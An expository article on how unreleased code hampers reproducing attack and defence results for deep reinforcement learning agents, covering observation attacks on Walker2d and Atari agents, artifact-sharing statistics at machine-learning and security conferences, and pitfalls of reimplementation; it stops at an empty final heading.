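# Unreleased code in security research on deep reinforcement learning, and its effect on reproducing attack and defence results

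## What it takes to reproduce an attack on a reinforcement learning agent

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. Engineers have applied it to games such as Go, robots, self-driving vehicles and power grid management. Deep RL is also vulnerable to deliberate attack. In *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020) regard this vulnerability as a barrier to using deep RL in critical systems until researchers find remedies.

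Most security papers on deep reinforcement learning follow the same pattern. The researchers attack a trained agent and measure how much reward it still collects, and they may then propose a defence and measure again. To check that measurement, another team has to run the attack, the agent and the simulated world in which the agent acts. If the researchers never released one of these, or released something that no longer runs, the other team must either trust the published number or rebuild the experiment from the paper's description.

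### The agent and its score

A common test case is Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. It belongs to Gymnasium, a collection of deep RL environments that the Farama Foundation maintains. The foundation's documentation page, *Walker2D*, describes the whole task. At every time step, the agent receives an observation of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, the matching velocities, and the robot's forward speed. It responds with an action of six numbers, the torques at the joints. The policy is the trained network that maps observations to actions, and it can be very small. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) use two layers of 64 neurons in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*.

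At each step the robot earns 1 point for staying upright plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for large torques. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time, and ends early if the robot falls. The total reward from one episode, called the return, is the usual measure of performance. A robot that stays up for the whole episode earns a return of about 5,000 if it averages 4 metres per second and about 1,000 if it stands still.

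### Kinds of attack

In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker tampers with: the environment, observations, rewards, actions or policy. In an observation attack, the attacker alters the numbers that reach a trained agent without changing the environment itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts rewards or data during training so that the agent learns the wrong behaviour. A backdoor is a poisoned policy that behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. A hostile opponent is a second agent in the same environment, which the attacker trains to make the agent under attack fail. Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this approach in 2019.

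Observation attacks are the easiest to state exactly, and their history in deep RL begins with Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. Other researchers had already shown that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. Huang's team applied the idea to agents trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C to play four Atari games from screen images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by no more than 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. Kos and Song (2017) reported in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that very small perturbations also fool an agent playing Pong.

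A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image. Huang and colleagues note that rounding the image back to 8 bits would erase the attack, so it works only if the code adds the perturbation after converting the screen to floating-point numbers. A second team that added it to the raw screen would measure no effect and might reasonably conclude that the result was false.

### The observation attack, formally

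Write s for the true state and s̃ for what the agent receives. The attacker may choose any s̃ that satisfies

‖s̃ − s‖∞ ≤ ε

where ‖·‖∞ means the largest absolute difference in any single coordinate and ε is the perturbation budget. On Walker2d the attacker may therefore shift all 17 numbers at once, but none of them by more than ε. The agent picks its action from s̃, and the simulator computes the next state from the true s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turned this setting into a formal decision problem and proved results about it, among them that no single policy need be best in every state once the attacker plays optimally.

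The attacker still has to find a damaging s̃. Huang's team used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

s̃ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ J(θ, s, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the probabilities that the policy gives to each action, and J for a loss that is low when the policy puts all its probability on the action it already prefers. Raising J pushes the policy away from that action. The sign function comes from the linear case. If a network's output were wᵀs, the most damaging change within the budget would move every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the output would shift by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The Atari policies take 28,224 inputs (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels), so this shift can be large even though no pixel visibly changes.

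A DQN agent always takes its top-scoring action, so the gradient of J in the attack formula is zero almost everywhere and the attack as written does nothing. Huang and colleagues solved this by converting the scores into probabilities, but only when computing the attack. They explain this step in the paper. If it had appeared only in their code, a reader working from the formula would have built an attack that had no effect.

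Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step several times with a smaller step size η:

sₖ₊₁ = Π( sₖ + η · sign(∇J(θ, sₖ, y)) ), starting from s₀ = s

The projection Π clips each coordinate to within ε of the true state. Because the attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, PGD works better than FGSM on a nonlinear network. Zhang and colleagues ran ten steps against a Pong agent with a budget of 1/255, and the agent's score fell from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. They also tried 50 steps on their best-defended agents to check that a longer search did no more damage.

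Walker2d has continuous actions rather than a short list of options, so an attacker can't simply aim to make the policy choose something other than its top-ranked action. The attacker must choose another objective, and that choice greatly affects the result. In the 2020 experiments, one undefended Walker2d agent had a return of 4,619.5 without an attack. At ε = 0.05, random noise reduced the return to 4,480. An attack that changed the action as much as possible reduced it to 4,469, and one guided by the victim's own critic (the network that estimates future reward during training) reduced it only to 4,589. Zhang and colleagues then trained a new critic by observing the victim, with an added penalty that keeps its estimates stable under small changes of action. An attack guided by this critic reduced the return to 913.7. The agent and ε were the same in every test, so a team that knew both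 but not this last attack could have called the agent robust.

A learned adversary is an attacker that is itself a trained policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fixes the victim's policy, so that the victim and simulator together form one environment for the attacker. The attacker observes the state s and outputs a perturbation, which the code clips to the budget. It earns −r whenever the victim earns a reward r, and any deep RL algorithm can then train it.

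A learned adversary has to be able to run the victim but doesn't need its gradients. It also optimises over the whole episode, whereas FGSM and PGD work on one observation at a time. On Walker2d, it cut an undefended agent's return from 4,472 to 1,086, compared with 1,336 for the previous best attack. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the earlier attack cut the return from 5,687 to 268, while the learned adversary cut it to −872, which means the robot walked backwards. However, the adversary needs its own training run and settings, and if it is poorly tuned, the victim will seem more robust than it is.

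### Reproduction and reimplementation

Computer scientists have used "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently for two different ways of checking a result. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results have been confirmed, exchanged its definitions of the two terms in 2020 to match usage in other sciences. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is reproduced when an independent group obtains it with the authors' artifacts, meaning the code, trained weights, data or logs that they released, and replicated when the group obtains it with artifacts that it developed completely independently. Badges from before the change carry the opposite meanings, so "reimplementation" is a safer word than "replication" for writing the method anew from the paper.

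A successful reproduction confirms that the code produces the reported number, but not that the code does what the paper describes, because any bug is reproduced too. Reimplementation tests the idea independently of the original code, so a success is stronger evidence. But a failure is hard to interpret, because the original may be wrong or the second team may have missed a detail such as the DQN trick above. Without the original code, there is often no way to tell which.

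### What a second team needs

In an invented example, an attack on a Walker2d agent reduces its return from 5,000 to 900 at ε = 0.1. Standing still for a full episode earns about 1,000, so a return of 900 implies that the attacked robot usually falls over early or moves backwards. To check the result, another team would need everything in this table.

| Item | What the team loses without it |
|---|---|
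| Environment version | The robot may walk under different physics, and neither 5,000 nor 900 need reappear. |
| Victim's training code | It cannot tell a weakness of the training method from a weakness of one network. |
| Checkpoint (the saved weights, with whatever is needed to run them) | It must train its own victim, and then it attacks a different network. |
| Observation normalisation | The weights receive inputs on the wrong scale, and ε = 0.1 has no definite size. |
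| Attack code | It may build a weaker attack under the same name. |
| Attack settings | A return well above 900 may reflect poor tuning and nothing else. |
| Random seeds | It cannot repeat the same run, so chance and error look alike. |
| Evaluation script | It does not know which episodes, agents or attackers the 900 summarises. |

A policy trained in one version of an environment may face a different task in another. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5 gives both feet 1.9, so the right foot slides less and needs more force to move. The Farama Foundation also corrected a bug that gave the bonus for staying upright even on steps when the robot had fallen, though under the default settings the episode ends at that point, so the error adds only about one point. Versions 2 and 3 depend on an older interface to the physics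 engine, MuJoCo, and the Farama Foundation offers only limited support for that interface. MuJoCo's exact behaviour also changes slightly between releases. Andam and colleagues found that existing attack and defence code still relies on version 2 environments, with checkpoints that load only in the code that made them.

Normalisation is easier to overlook. Training code for these robots usually rescales each observed value by its running mean and spread, and Zhang and colleagues apply the budget to the rescaled values. An ε of 0.1 then means a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a different physical amount for the height of the torso than for the speed of a foot. The means and spreads come from the agent's experience in training. They are not part of the network's weights, so a release that contains only the weights may omit them.

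Seeds and evaluation scripts matter because deep RL results vary so much. Each Walker2d episode starts from a slightly random position, so researchers average results across many episodes. Both Zhang papers used 50, and Andam and colleagues used 1,000 per attack. Variation between training runs is the larger worry. Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the random initial weights alone affect what an agent experiences and so what policy it learns. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setup, attacked all of them, and reported the lowest return that the agent with median robustness received across hundreds of attackers. This procedure is careful, but it means that a team that trained one agent and ran one attack would be measuring something else, even if it had every other item in the table.

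The records needed to reproduce an attack don't take much storage. For each training run, the library that Andam and colleagues released saves the weights, the normalisation statistics, the list of environment modifications, the full configuration and the exact launch command. For each attack, it saves the configuration, the seeds and the reward from every episode.

Partial release is common enough in machine learning that Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three cases: no code, trained weights with the code to run them, and the full training code as well. With only the weights and the code to run them, a second team can attack the same victim and may well get 900, but it would not know whether a newly trained victim would fall as far. Zhang and colleagues set out to answer that question by retraining their Walker2d agents at least 15 times and attacking every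 one. If the adversary is also a trained network, repeating the attack requires the victim's weights and either the adversary's weights or the code and settings used to train it.

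## How often code is released, and what conferences require

Nobody appears to have counted how many papers on attacks against deep RL come with code. Existing counts cover machine learning or computer security as a whole, and their overall figures range from about 20% to 50% of papers, depending on the conferences covered and the method used to search for code. Papers on deep RL attacks appear at both machine learning and security conferences, so a rate in that range is plausible, but still a guess.

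Some of the best-known papers released code that other teams built on. Zhang and colleagues published one defence in 2020 and another in 2021. Andam and colleagues report that the code for the 2021 defence extends the 2020 code, and that WocaR-RL, a later defence, extends the 2021 code. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that compete in games such as sumo wrestling. An earlier team had trained these agents and published its source code and model weights.

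Famous papers aren't representative, though, since a paper becomes famous partly because other people can run its code. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that machine-learning papers with public code get more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it, but they note that this is only a correlation. Whatever the cause, a list of landmark attacks would probably overstate how often researchers release code.

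The closest survey by subject is *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), which covers 66 papers that use deep RL for security tasks such as evading malware detectors and defending networks. It excludes research on the security of deep RL agents themselves, and it assesses how completely each paper described its learning problem, not whether its code was public. Only 27 papers (41%) fully defined what the agent observes, what it can do, how the environment responds and what earns reward. Another 35 left part of this unclear, and 4 left the problem undefined. The most common gap was the state the agent works from, which 22 papers did not fully specify. If papers on attacking RL agents have similar gaps, a second team would often need the code just to find out what the experiment was.

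### Counts from machine-learning conferences

Hicsonmez and colleagues made the largest count, downloading 55,377 papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 by five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences (CVPR, ICCV, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A script extracted every web link from each paper, and a small language model picked the link most likely to lead to the paper's own code. The script then tried to copy each repository, and the model inspected the files for training code, test code and trained weights. The researchers adjusted the model's instructions until its answers matched human judgements on a sample of 100 papers. They think the remaining errors slightly overstate how much code is available.

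Their combined counts show training or test code for 46% of the papers. Such figures depend heavily on the search method. Paper2Code, which presents a system that writes code from papers, searched only the abstracts of papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 and found code for 20%. Hicsonmez and colleagues later searched the full text of papers from the same three conferences and found code for about 50%.

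This table shows the percentage of papers with each kind of release at each conference's previous edition and in 2025. The previous edition was in 2024, except for ICCV, which takes place every two years.

| Conference | Training or test code | Training code | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46 → 44 | 43 → 39 | 29 → 26 |
| ICCV | 48 → 41 | 46 → 35 | 30 → 25 |
| ICLR | 53 → 53 | 49 → 47 | 22 → 23 |
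| ICML | 44 → 44 | 41 → 39 | 16 → 16 |
| NeurIPS | 51 → 49 | 47 → 36 | 21 → 17 |

Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a marked decline in code sharing at all five conferences in 2025. Their counts support this for training code, but the share of papers with code of either kind barely changed at ICLR and ICML.

Released weights may matter more than released code to anyone checking an attack. At ICML in 2025, 44% of papers had code but only 16% had weights. If deep RL papers follow the same pattern, a second team must usually train its own victim agent, even when the code is public.

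The NeurIPS figures need caution because they may be too low or too high. Since 2024 almost every NeurIPS paper has contained at least one link, probably because the checklist at the end of each paper links to the conference's own code policy. In 2025 the language model identified a supposed code link in 96% of NeurIPS papers, but the script failed to copy anything from 41% of those links, up from 25% the year before. If the model sometimes returned the policy link instead of the real repository, the count missed some code. The 2025 total for training or test code also looks too high compared with the separate counts for each, because only about half of the papers in that total had both kinds, down from 85% in 2024.

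The researchers also sorted the papers into ten topics and report that sharing fell in all but a few. One topic is reinforcement learning and decision making, and another is trustworthy, fair and robust machine learning. Each paper received only one topic, so a paper on attacking a deep RL agent could fall under either. Both topics also include much unrelated work, so neither topic's sharing rate would isolate the literature on attacks.

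### Counts from security conferences

A link to a repository does not guarantee that the code runs. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* by running the code, which took an estimated eight person-years. They collected 744 papers that trained a machine-learning model and appeared between 2013 and 2022 at the four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security). Many of these papers use machine learning as a tool, for example to guess passwords or detect malware, so the sample is much broader than attacks on machine learning, let alone on deep RL.

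The team found code for 298 papers, or 40%. It searched the papers, the authors' pages and the rest of the web, and found one link only in a Twitter thread. It then followed each repository's instructions, spent up to an hour fixing problems, and trained models for up to ten hours where necessary. The team counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

Later papers give different figures for how many of the artifacts ran. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) gives 44%, and *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) gives 46%. The original paper gives 44%, but 42% in one place. The 42% matches the sum of its categories: 20% of artifacts ran and gave the published results, 4% ran and gave different results, and 18% ran but lacked some argument or output.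 These percentages are of the 298 papers with code. Of all 744 papers, about 18% had code that ran and 8% had code that reproduced the results.

Code counted as a failure if it didn't work after an hour of repairs, so a team that spent longer would have got some of it working. The ten-hour limit would be especially restrictive for deep RL. Only 17% of the artifacts included a trained model, so the evaluators often had to train one. Reproducing a defence result that depends on many agents, each attacked by many learned adversaries, could take far more than ten hours even if the code worked perfectly.

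Only 28% of the artifacts worked without repair, and 13% came with a readme file with nothing but a title. The most common obstacle was a missing or outdated software package. One paper claimed a performance gain, but its code printed only "DONE!". The papers often did not supply the missing details either, since 267 of the 744 did not describe their model's settings at all.

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, repeated the exercise on four more specialised conferences (ACSAC, AsiaCCS, EuroS&P and WiSec), this time including every paper, whether or not it used machine learning.

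| Sample | Papers | Papers with artifacts | Artifacts that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning papers at four leading security conferences, 2013–2022 | 744 | 298 (40%) | 44% |
| All papers at four applied security conferences, 2013–2023 | 2,009 | 579 (29%) | 35% |
| Machine-learning papers within the second sample | 324 | 115 (36%) | 39% |

These averages understate how often security researchers share code now, because sharing has risen steeply. At the applied conferences, the share of papers with artifacts grew from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share with code that ran grew from 1% to 21%. In *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search almost 9,000 papers from the four leading conferences since 2000, and also found a steady increase. If deep RL followed the general trend, older attack papers are less likely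 to have code than recent ones.

Broad counts of "artifacts" can also include papers that share no code. Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, collected 1,892 artifacts from papers at the four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 504 (more than a quarter) contained no source code, only material such as datasets, documents or model weights. The sample came from another team's records of artifacts, so it does not show what share of papers release code.

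### What conferences require

NeurIPS, which published the 2020 defence by Zhang and colleagues, encourages authors to release code but does not require it. In a checklist at the end of the paper, authors answer yes, no or NA (not applicable) to an item on open access to data and code, and briefly justify their answer. Those who answer yes should supply the exact command and software environment needed to run the experiments. Reviewers may not reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark. The conference expects every paper to offer some reasonable way to reproduce its results, but a detailed description can be enough.

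*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces SHIFT, an attack designed to change the meaning of what an agent sees while avoiding detection. The paper answers yes to the form's question about code and includes its code in the supplementary material. However, it answers NA to a later question about documenting new assets such as code, and the guidelines reserve that answer for papers that release no new assets.

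*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) answered NA to the question about code itself, and explained that the workshop's submission form did not accept code. Under the guidelines, NA means that a paper has no experiments requiring code. Anyone who tallied the answers without reading the justifications would misclassify both papers on one question or the other. Two papers are far too few to estimate how common any answer is.

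Keita and Homan's more basic objection is that nobody verifies the answers. An honest researcher may find the checklist a useful reminder, but someone who invented a result could answer yes to everything. The other machine-learning conferences are no stricter. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, ICLR, CVPR and ICCV also encourage authors to submit code but let reviewers ignore it. ICML's instructions are ambiguous because the availability of code counts towards the decision, but reviewers may decide whether to open the supplementary material.

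Security conferences rely more on artifact evaluation, in which a volunteer committee examines what has been released with accepted papers. The committee can award up to three badges, for artifacts that are available, artifacts that run, and results that the committee reproduced. At most conferences, authors can skip the process without penalty. IEEE S&P, for example, "strongly encouraged" authors with papers accepted for 2026 to take part.

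Among the leading security conferences, the USENIX Security Symposium has the strictest rules on sharing artifacts. For the 2026 symposium, authors had to share their artifacts through an anonymous link when they submitted the paper, or explain in the submission why they could not. If the reviewers rejected the explanation, the authors had to share the artifacts or lose the paper's place. After conditional acceptance, the committee checked that all the promised artifacts were public, matched the original submission, and covered the paper's main contributions. The final copy had to be on a permanent archive such as Zenodo rather than only on GitHub, where the owner can delete or change a repository.

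This mandatory check covers availability only. Authors choose whether to apply for the other two badges, so a paper can satisfy the policy with code that nobody on the committee has run. The rule would still help someone checking a deep RL attack, because even a broken attack script shows which objective the attacker used and how many steps the attack took, and a second team can try to repair it.

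Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that machine-learning conferences will ever make code compulsory, so they propose requiring only the experiment logs, the raw results and the script that calculates the published figures. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, checking a short script took about 5 minutes and a longer one 45 minutes to an hour. For an attack on a deep RL agent, the raw results could be the return from every episode, from which a reviewer could recalculate the average.

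Authors could still forge those files, as the proposal acknowledges. Keita and Homan want an independent service to sign a record of each run so that authors cannot alter it afterwards. Either scheme would help to show that a reported number came from a real experiment, but not that the attack was strong, because a weak attack also produces genuine logs.

### Whether the rules have changed anything

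The evidence on evaluation committees is mixed. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.068) between the share of papers with code before 2020, when USENIX Security introduced its committee, and the share from 2020 onwards. If the committee had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

This was a weak test of whether committees work. It covered all four conferences, but only USENIX Security had a committee during the period, so most of the "after" papers could not have gone through one. It also had only three years of data after the change. Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because code sharing was also rising at conferences without committees.

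The original researchers tested only whether committees improved the availability of code, although Keita and Homan write that there was no significant improvement in "availability or functionality". The researchers noticed that USENIX papers whose authors went through evaluation were more likely to have working code, but they had too few cases for a statistical test.

Olszewski and colleagues' 2025 study offers better evidence, because ACSAC and WiSec both introduced artifact evaluation committees in 2017. At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts ran more often than unevaluated ones, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec the interval was −18 to 27 points, so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit or some harm. The researchers suggest that the difference in procedure explains the contrast. ACSAC's evaluators spend a month exchanging messages with authors,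 who can fix problems as they arise, whereas WiSec's evaluators test what they receive and report the outcome.

That explanation is plausible, but authors choose whether to submit their artifacts for evaluation, and those with working code have more reason to do so. This choice may account for some of the difference at ACSAC. The study cannot separate the two effects, although the problem is smaller in the most recent years, when over 90% of ACSAC's artifacts were evaluated.

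Compulsory sharing is newer, and two sources measure its effects differently, one by participation in artifact evaluation and the other by how much is shared. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security*, an online comparison of artifact evaluation at different conferences, credits mandates such as the one USENIX Security adopted in 2025 with more than doubling participation in a single year. Vansteenhuyse and colleagues found that recent policy changes did not consistently coincide with more sharing. Both findings can be true. If many authors were already putting their code on GitHub, a mandate could double the number who submit it to a committee while adding much less newly public code.

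Vansteenhuyse's team found a clear move towards stable hosting that coincided with the policy changes. In their 2023 sample, Olszewski and colleagues found 95% of the available artifacts on GitHub, and in 2025 they found 56 broken links, more than half of them in papers from the previous four years. A permanent archive would prevent many of those losses, though it would not help with code that depends on an obsolete simulator.

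A badge records that the code worked for particular people at a particular time. Olszewski and colleagues tried to run 22 artifacts from ACSAC and WiSec that had the badge for reproduced results. About two-thirds ran, some after minor edits, and roughly a quarter did not run at all. Most of the failures occurred because the artifacts needed unreleased data or special equipment. One paper had all three badges even though its public artifact produced only supplementary figures.

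*Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* (2026), from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), describes a similar problem with badged artifacts, which ISI researchers found could be made considerably easier for others to reuse. In deep RL security research, reuse is often the main purpose of releasing code, because researchers need existing defences to test new attacks and existing attacks to test new defences.

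### Why researchers withhold code

Researchers seldom say why they withhold material. In their 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues found no explanation in 243 of the 269 papers whose data were unavailable. About 7% cited sensitive data, such as personal information, and 3% cited proprietary data. No comparable count exists for code. Privacy should be a less common obstacle for deep RL, since an agent like the Walker2d robot generates its own data in a public simulator. It could still matter for an agent that a company trained on customer records or on a private model of a power grid.

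The best available account of why code isn't released is based on experience rather than a survey. Hicsonmez and colleagues say they usually hear one of three explanations: the authors had no time to tidy the code, the person who wrote it has left, or their company won't allow its release. They don't accept the first two. They argue that if the code is too messy to publish, the results may also be unreliable, and that a research group should expect an intern to leave and plan for it.

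The argument about messy code is slightly overstated. Untidy code can still produce correct results, and preparing it for others to use takes time and brings the authors little obvious reward. Released code also needs maintenance, but Olszewski and colleagues point out that funding often ends soon after a paper appears, students move to other jobs, and nobody has much incentive to update code once a conference has accepted the paper. Deep RL code especially needs maintenance because it depends on both a machine-learning library and a simulator, and either can change.

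Companies may withhold code because of legal or security concerns, or to avoid helping competitors. Hicsonmez and colleagues reply that a company gains little by doing so if the paper contains enough detail for others to rebuild the method, and that the paper has little scientific value if it doesn't. The usual compromise is to release the weights and the code that runs them, sometimes under a restrictive licence, and keep the training code private. It is hard to say how much company policy contributes to missing code overall, because only 6% of papers in the 2023 security sample had industry involvement, too few for the researchers to compare with academic work.

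USENIX accepts licensing restrictions, non-disclosure agreements and ethical concerns as possible reasons for not sharing material. Ethical concerns can include the fear that someone will misuse an attack. The exemption applies only to the restricted material, so authors who cannot share a proprietary dataset must still share their source code. Sensitive files can go in an archive that requires permission to open them.

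About 1% of the papers in the 2023 security study promised future code or linked to an empty repository, sometimes years after publication. Hicsonmez and colleagues easily found machine-learning repositories that had displayed "code coming soon" for more than a year. Reviewers sometimes give a paper credit for such a promise, but the conference publishes the paper before anyone can tell whether the authors kept it. Hicsonmez's team therefore proposes that a reviewer check that every promised link leads to actual software before the conference begins.

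## Rebuilding an attack or defence from the paper alone

Suppose a team wants to check a published attack on a Walker2d agent, but the promised repository is still empty. It has to rebuild the environment, train a victim, write the attack, tune it, and compare the result with the published one. The paper leaves some decisions open at every step, and a wrong guess can change the result without causing an error message.

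### The work, step by step

A public environment such as Walker2d is the easiest part to rebuild because anyone can install it, but its default settings can affect the results, and an author who never changed them would have little reason to report them. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared implementations of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, on Atari games. The older library, Gym, let an episode run past 108,000 frames, while its successor, Gymnasium, stopped it there. On the game Atlantis, agents trained with Gym averaged 2.09 million points, while those from two codebases that used Gymnasium averaged 0.88 and 0.95 million. When the researchers imposed the same limit on the Gym setup, its average fell to 0.85 million.

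If a paper uses a custom environment, a second team has only the paper's description to work from. McFadden and colleagues surveyed 66 papers that apply deep RL to cybersecurity rather than attack RL agents, and 39 of them left part of the decision problem unspecified. Besides the gaps in the agent's state, 18 papers didn't fully explain how the environment responds to actions, 14 were unclear about the available actions, and 10 about the reward. Suppose a description states only that the agent is rewarded for detecting intrusions and penalized for false alarms. The agent may learn to flag everything if the penalty is small, or nothing if it is large.

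Most of these gaps do not arise for an attack on a Walker2d agent, because public code defines the task, but they would for an attack on an agent that runs a custom model of a power grid.

The team then trains a victim agent. A description such as "PPO with two layers of 64 neurons" leaves out choices needed to reproduce the training. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) examined such choices in more than 250,000 experiments. It found that the initial action distribution, which includes how widely an untrained agent varies its actions, was surprisingly important.

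A defended victim has more settings. One defence, ATLA-SA-PPO, trains the agent and an adversary in turn, and also penalises the agent for changing its behaviour when its observation shifts slightly. *RobustRLlib* (2026), which presents a library of such methods, lists 13 settings for it. Six of them differ among three simulated robots:

| Setting | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
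| Perturbation budget ε | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Weight of the penalty | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Learning rate of the agent's value network | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Learning rate of the adversary's policy | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate of the adversary's value network | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Initial spread of the agent's actions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If the authors had published only the Hopper settings, a team working on Walker2d might train the adversary with a learning rate more than 30 times too high.

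Even a careful appendix can leave some settings unclear. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the values its authors tried for several defences. For one, they tried four penalty weights, two values of another setting, and an "actor and critic learning rate" from a list of three. That makes 24 combinations if the two networks always share a rate, and 72 if they don't. The paper also says that for three established defences the authors raised ε slowly from zero and reached the full budget only after 75% of training, so a reader who knew only the final ε would train a different agent.

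Writing the attack can go wrong in ways that are hard to see. Take an attack that searches for the observation s̃ that changes the agent's action most, by following the gradient of

D( π(s), π(s̃) )

where D measures the difference between the agent's behaviour on the true and altered observations. If the search starts at s̃ = s, the difference is zero, which is its minimum, so the gradient is zero too and the attack never moves. The code has to start from a small random shift. A paper that gives the formula but not the starting point has left out the step that makes the attack work.

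PA-AD, as Andam and colleagues describe it, trains an adversary to choose an action for the victim. The attack then uses a gradient step to search for an observation within the budget that pushes the victim towards that action. On Walker2d the adversary therefore outputs 6 numbers instead of 17. But a team rebuilding the attack must know whether to take one gradient step or several, and whether the victim takes its average action or draws one at random.

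Tuning takes the most computing time. Researchers often report neither the settings they chose for a learned adversary nor the range they searched, so anyone rebuilding the attack has to repeat the search. Andam and colleagues needed about 8,300 CPU-hours per environment to test six defences against learned adversaries, which is nearly a year on a single processor. Few teams would use that much computing time to check another team's paper.

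Finally, the team compares its result with the published one, often by reading a graph. Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024), in *Open RL Benchmark*, reviewed the learning curves in influential deep RL papers and found no common way of presenting them. The shaded band around a curve could mean one standard deviation, half of one, the full range of results, or a 95% confidence interval. Some authors didn't say which, and some smoothed their curves without explaining how. The raw data were rarely available. A team whose curve falls 300 points below the published one may be unable to tell whether its reproduction failed or the gap is ordinary variation.

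### Why retraining makes deep RL harder

Someone rebuilding an attack on an image classifier can often download a standard network and a fixed set of test images, and then only has to rebuild the attack. In deep RL, a team without the original weights must also train a new victim agent. Small differences in code or random chance can grow during that training, because the agent's early actions affect the data it later learns from.

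*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compares agents trained with three public implementations of the same algorithm, TRPO, using the same listed settings. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they were 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828, so the third implementation was the worst on HalfCheetah but the best on Hopper. The implementations differed in details such as the optimiser for the value network. An agent that earns 205 on HalfCheetah has barely learned to run, and attacking it would provide little evidence about a published attack on an agent that earned 1,939.

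Network size mattered as much. PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah with two layers of 64 neurons and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 neurons. The larger network might have done better with other settings, but the researchers changed only one thing at a time.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" reports ten runs of TRPO on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different random seeds, averaged in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). This shows that changing only the seeds can produce such a difference, but not how often it does, because the paper shows only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five.

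Hundal and colleagues tested PPO implementations from five well-known libraries on 56 Atari games, with settings matched to the original publication. Three implementations beat a professional human player in about half of their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. Even the first three differed significantly on nine games. The frame limit explained three of those differences, but the researchers could not explain the other six, even though they had all the source code.

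They then repeated part of an earlier study with a different implementation of its algorithm, DDPG, and two of the three conclusions they tested no longer held. For example, the study had found that a network with layers of 400 and 300 neurons outperformed one with two layers of 100, but in the repeat the two performed equally well. Neither Henderson's team nor Hundal's measured resistance to attack, but it would be surprising if differences this large did not affect it.

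Reporting has improved since then. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson's team reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and most reported only an average. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging, with confidence intervals computed by repeatedly resampling the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that several well-known improvements on an Atari benchmark vanished or reversed under this analysis. *CIG* (2026), a paper on how agents explore, describes the method in its checklist as the accepted practice in the field.

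The number of training runs has changed less. *CIG* used five seeds, while Andam's team and *A Unified and Constrained View* used three. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained agents with 20 seeds and calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% of the average score in either direction with three seeds, and about 22% with five. Three seeds were too few to tell which method was best. These percentages apply to *CRAX*'s own tasks, but they suggest that a reimplementation could score far from a published three-seed average even if nobody had made a mistake.

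### Mistakes that make a defence look strong

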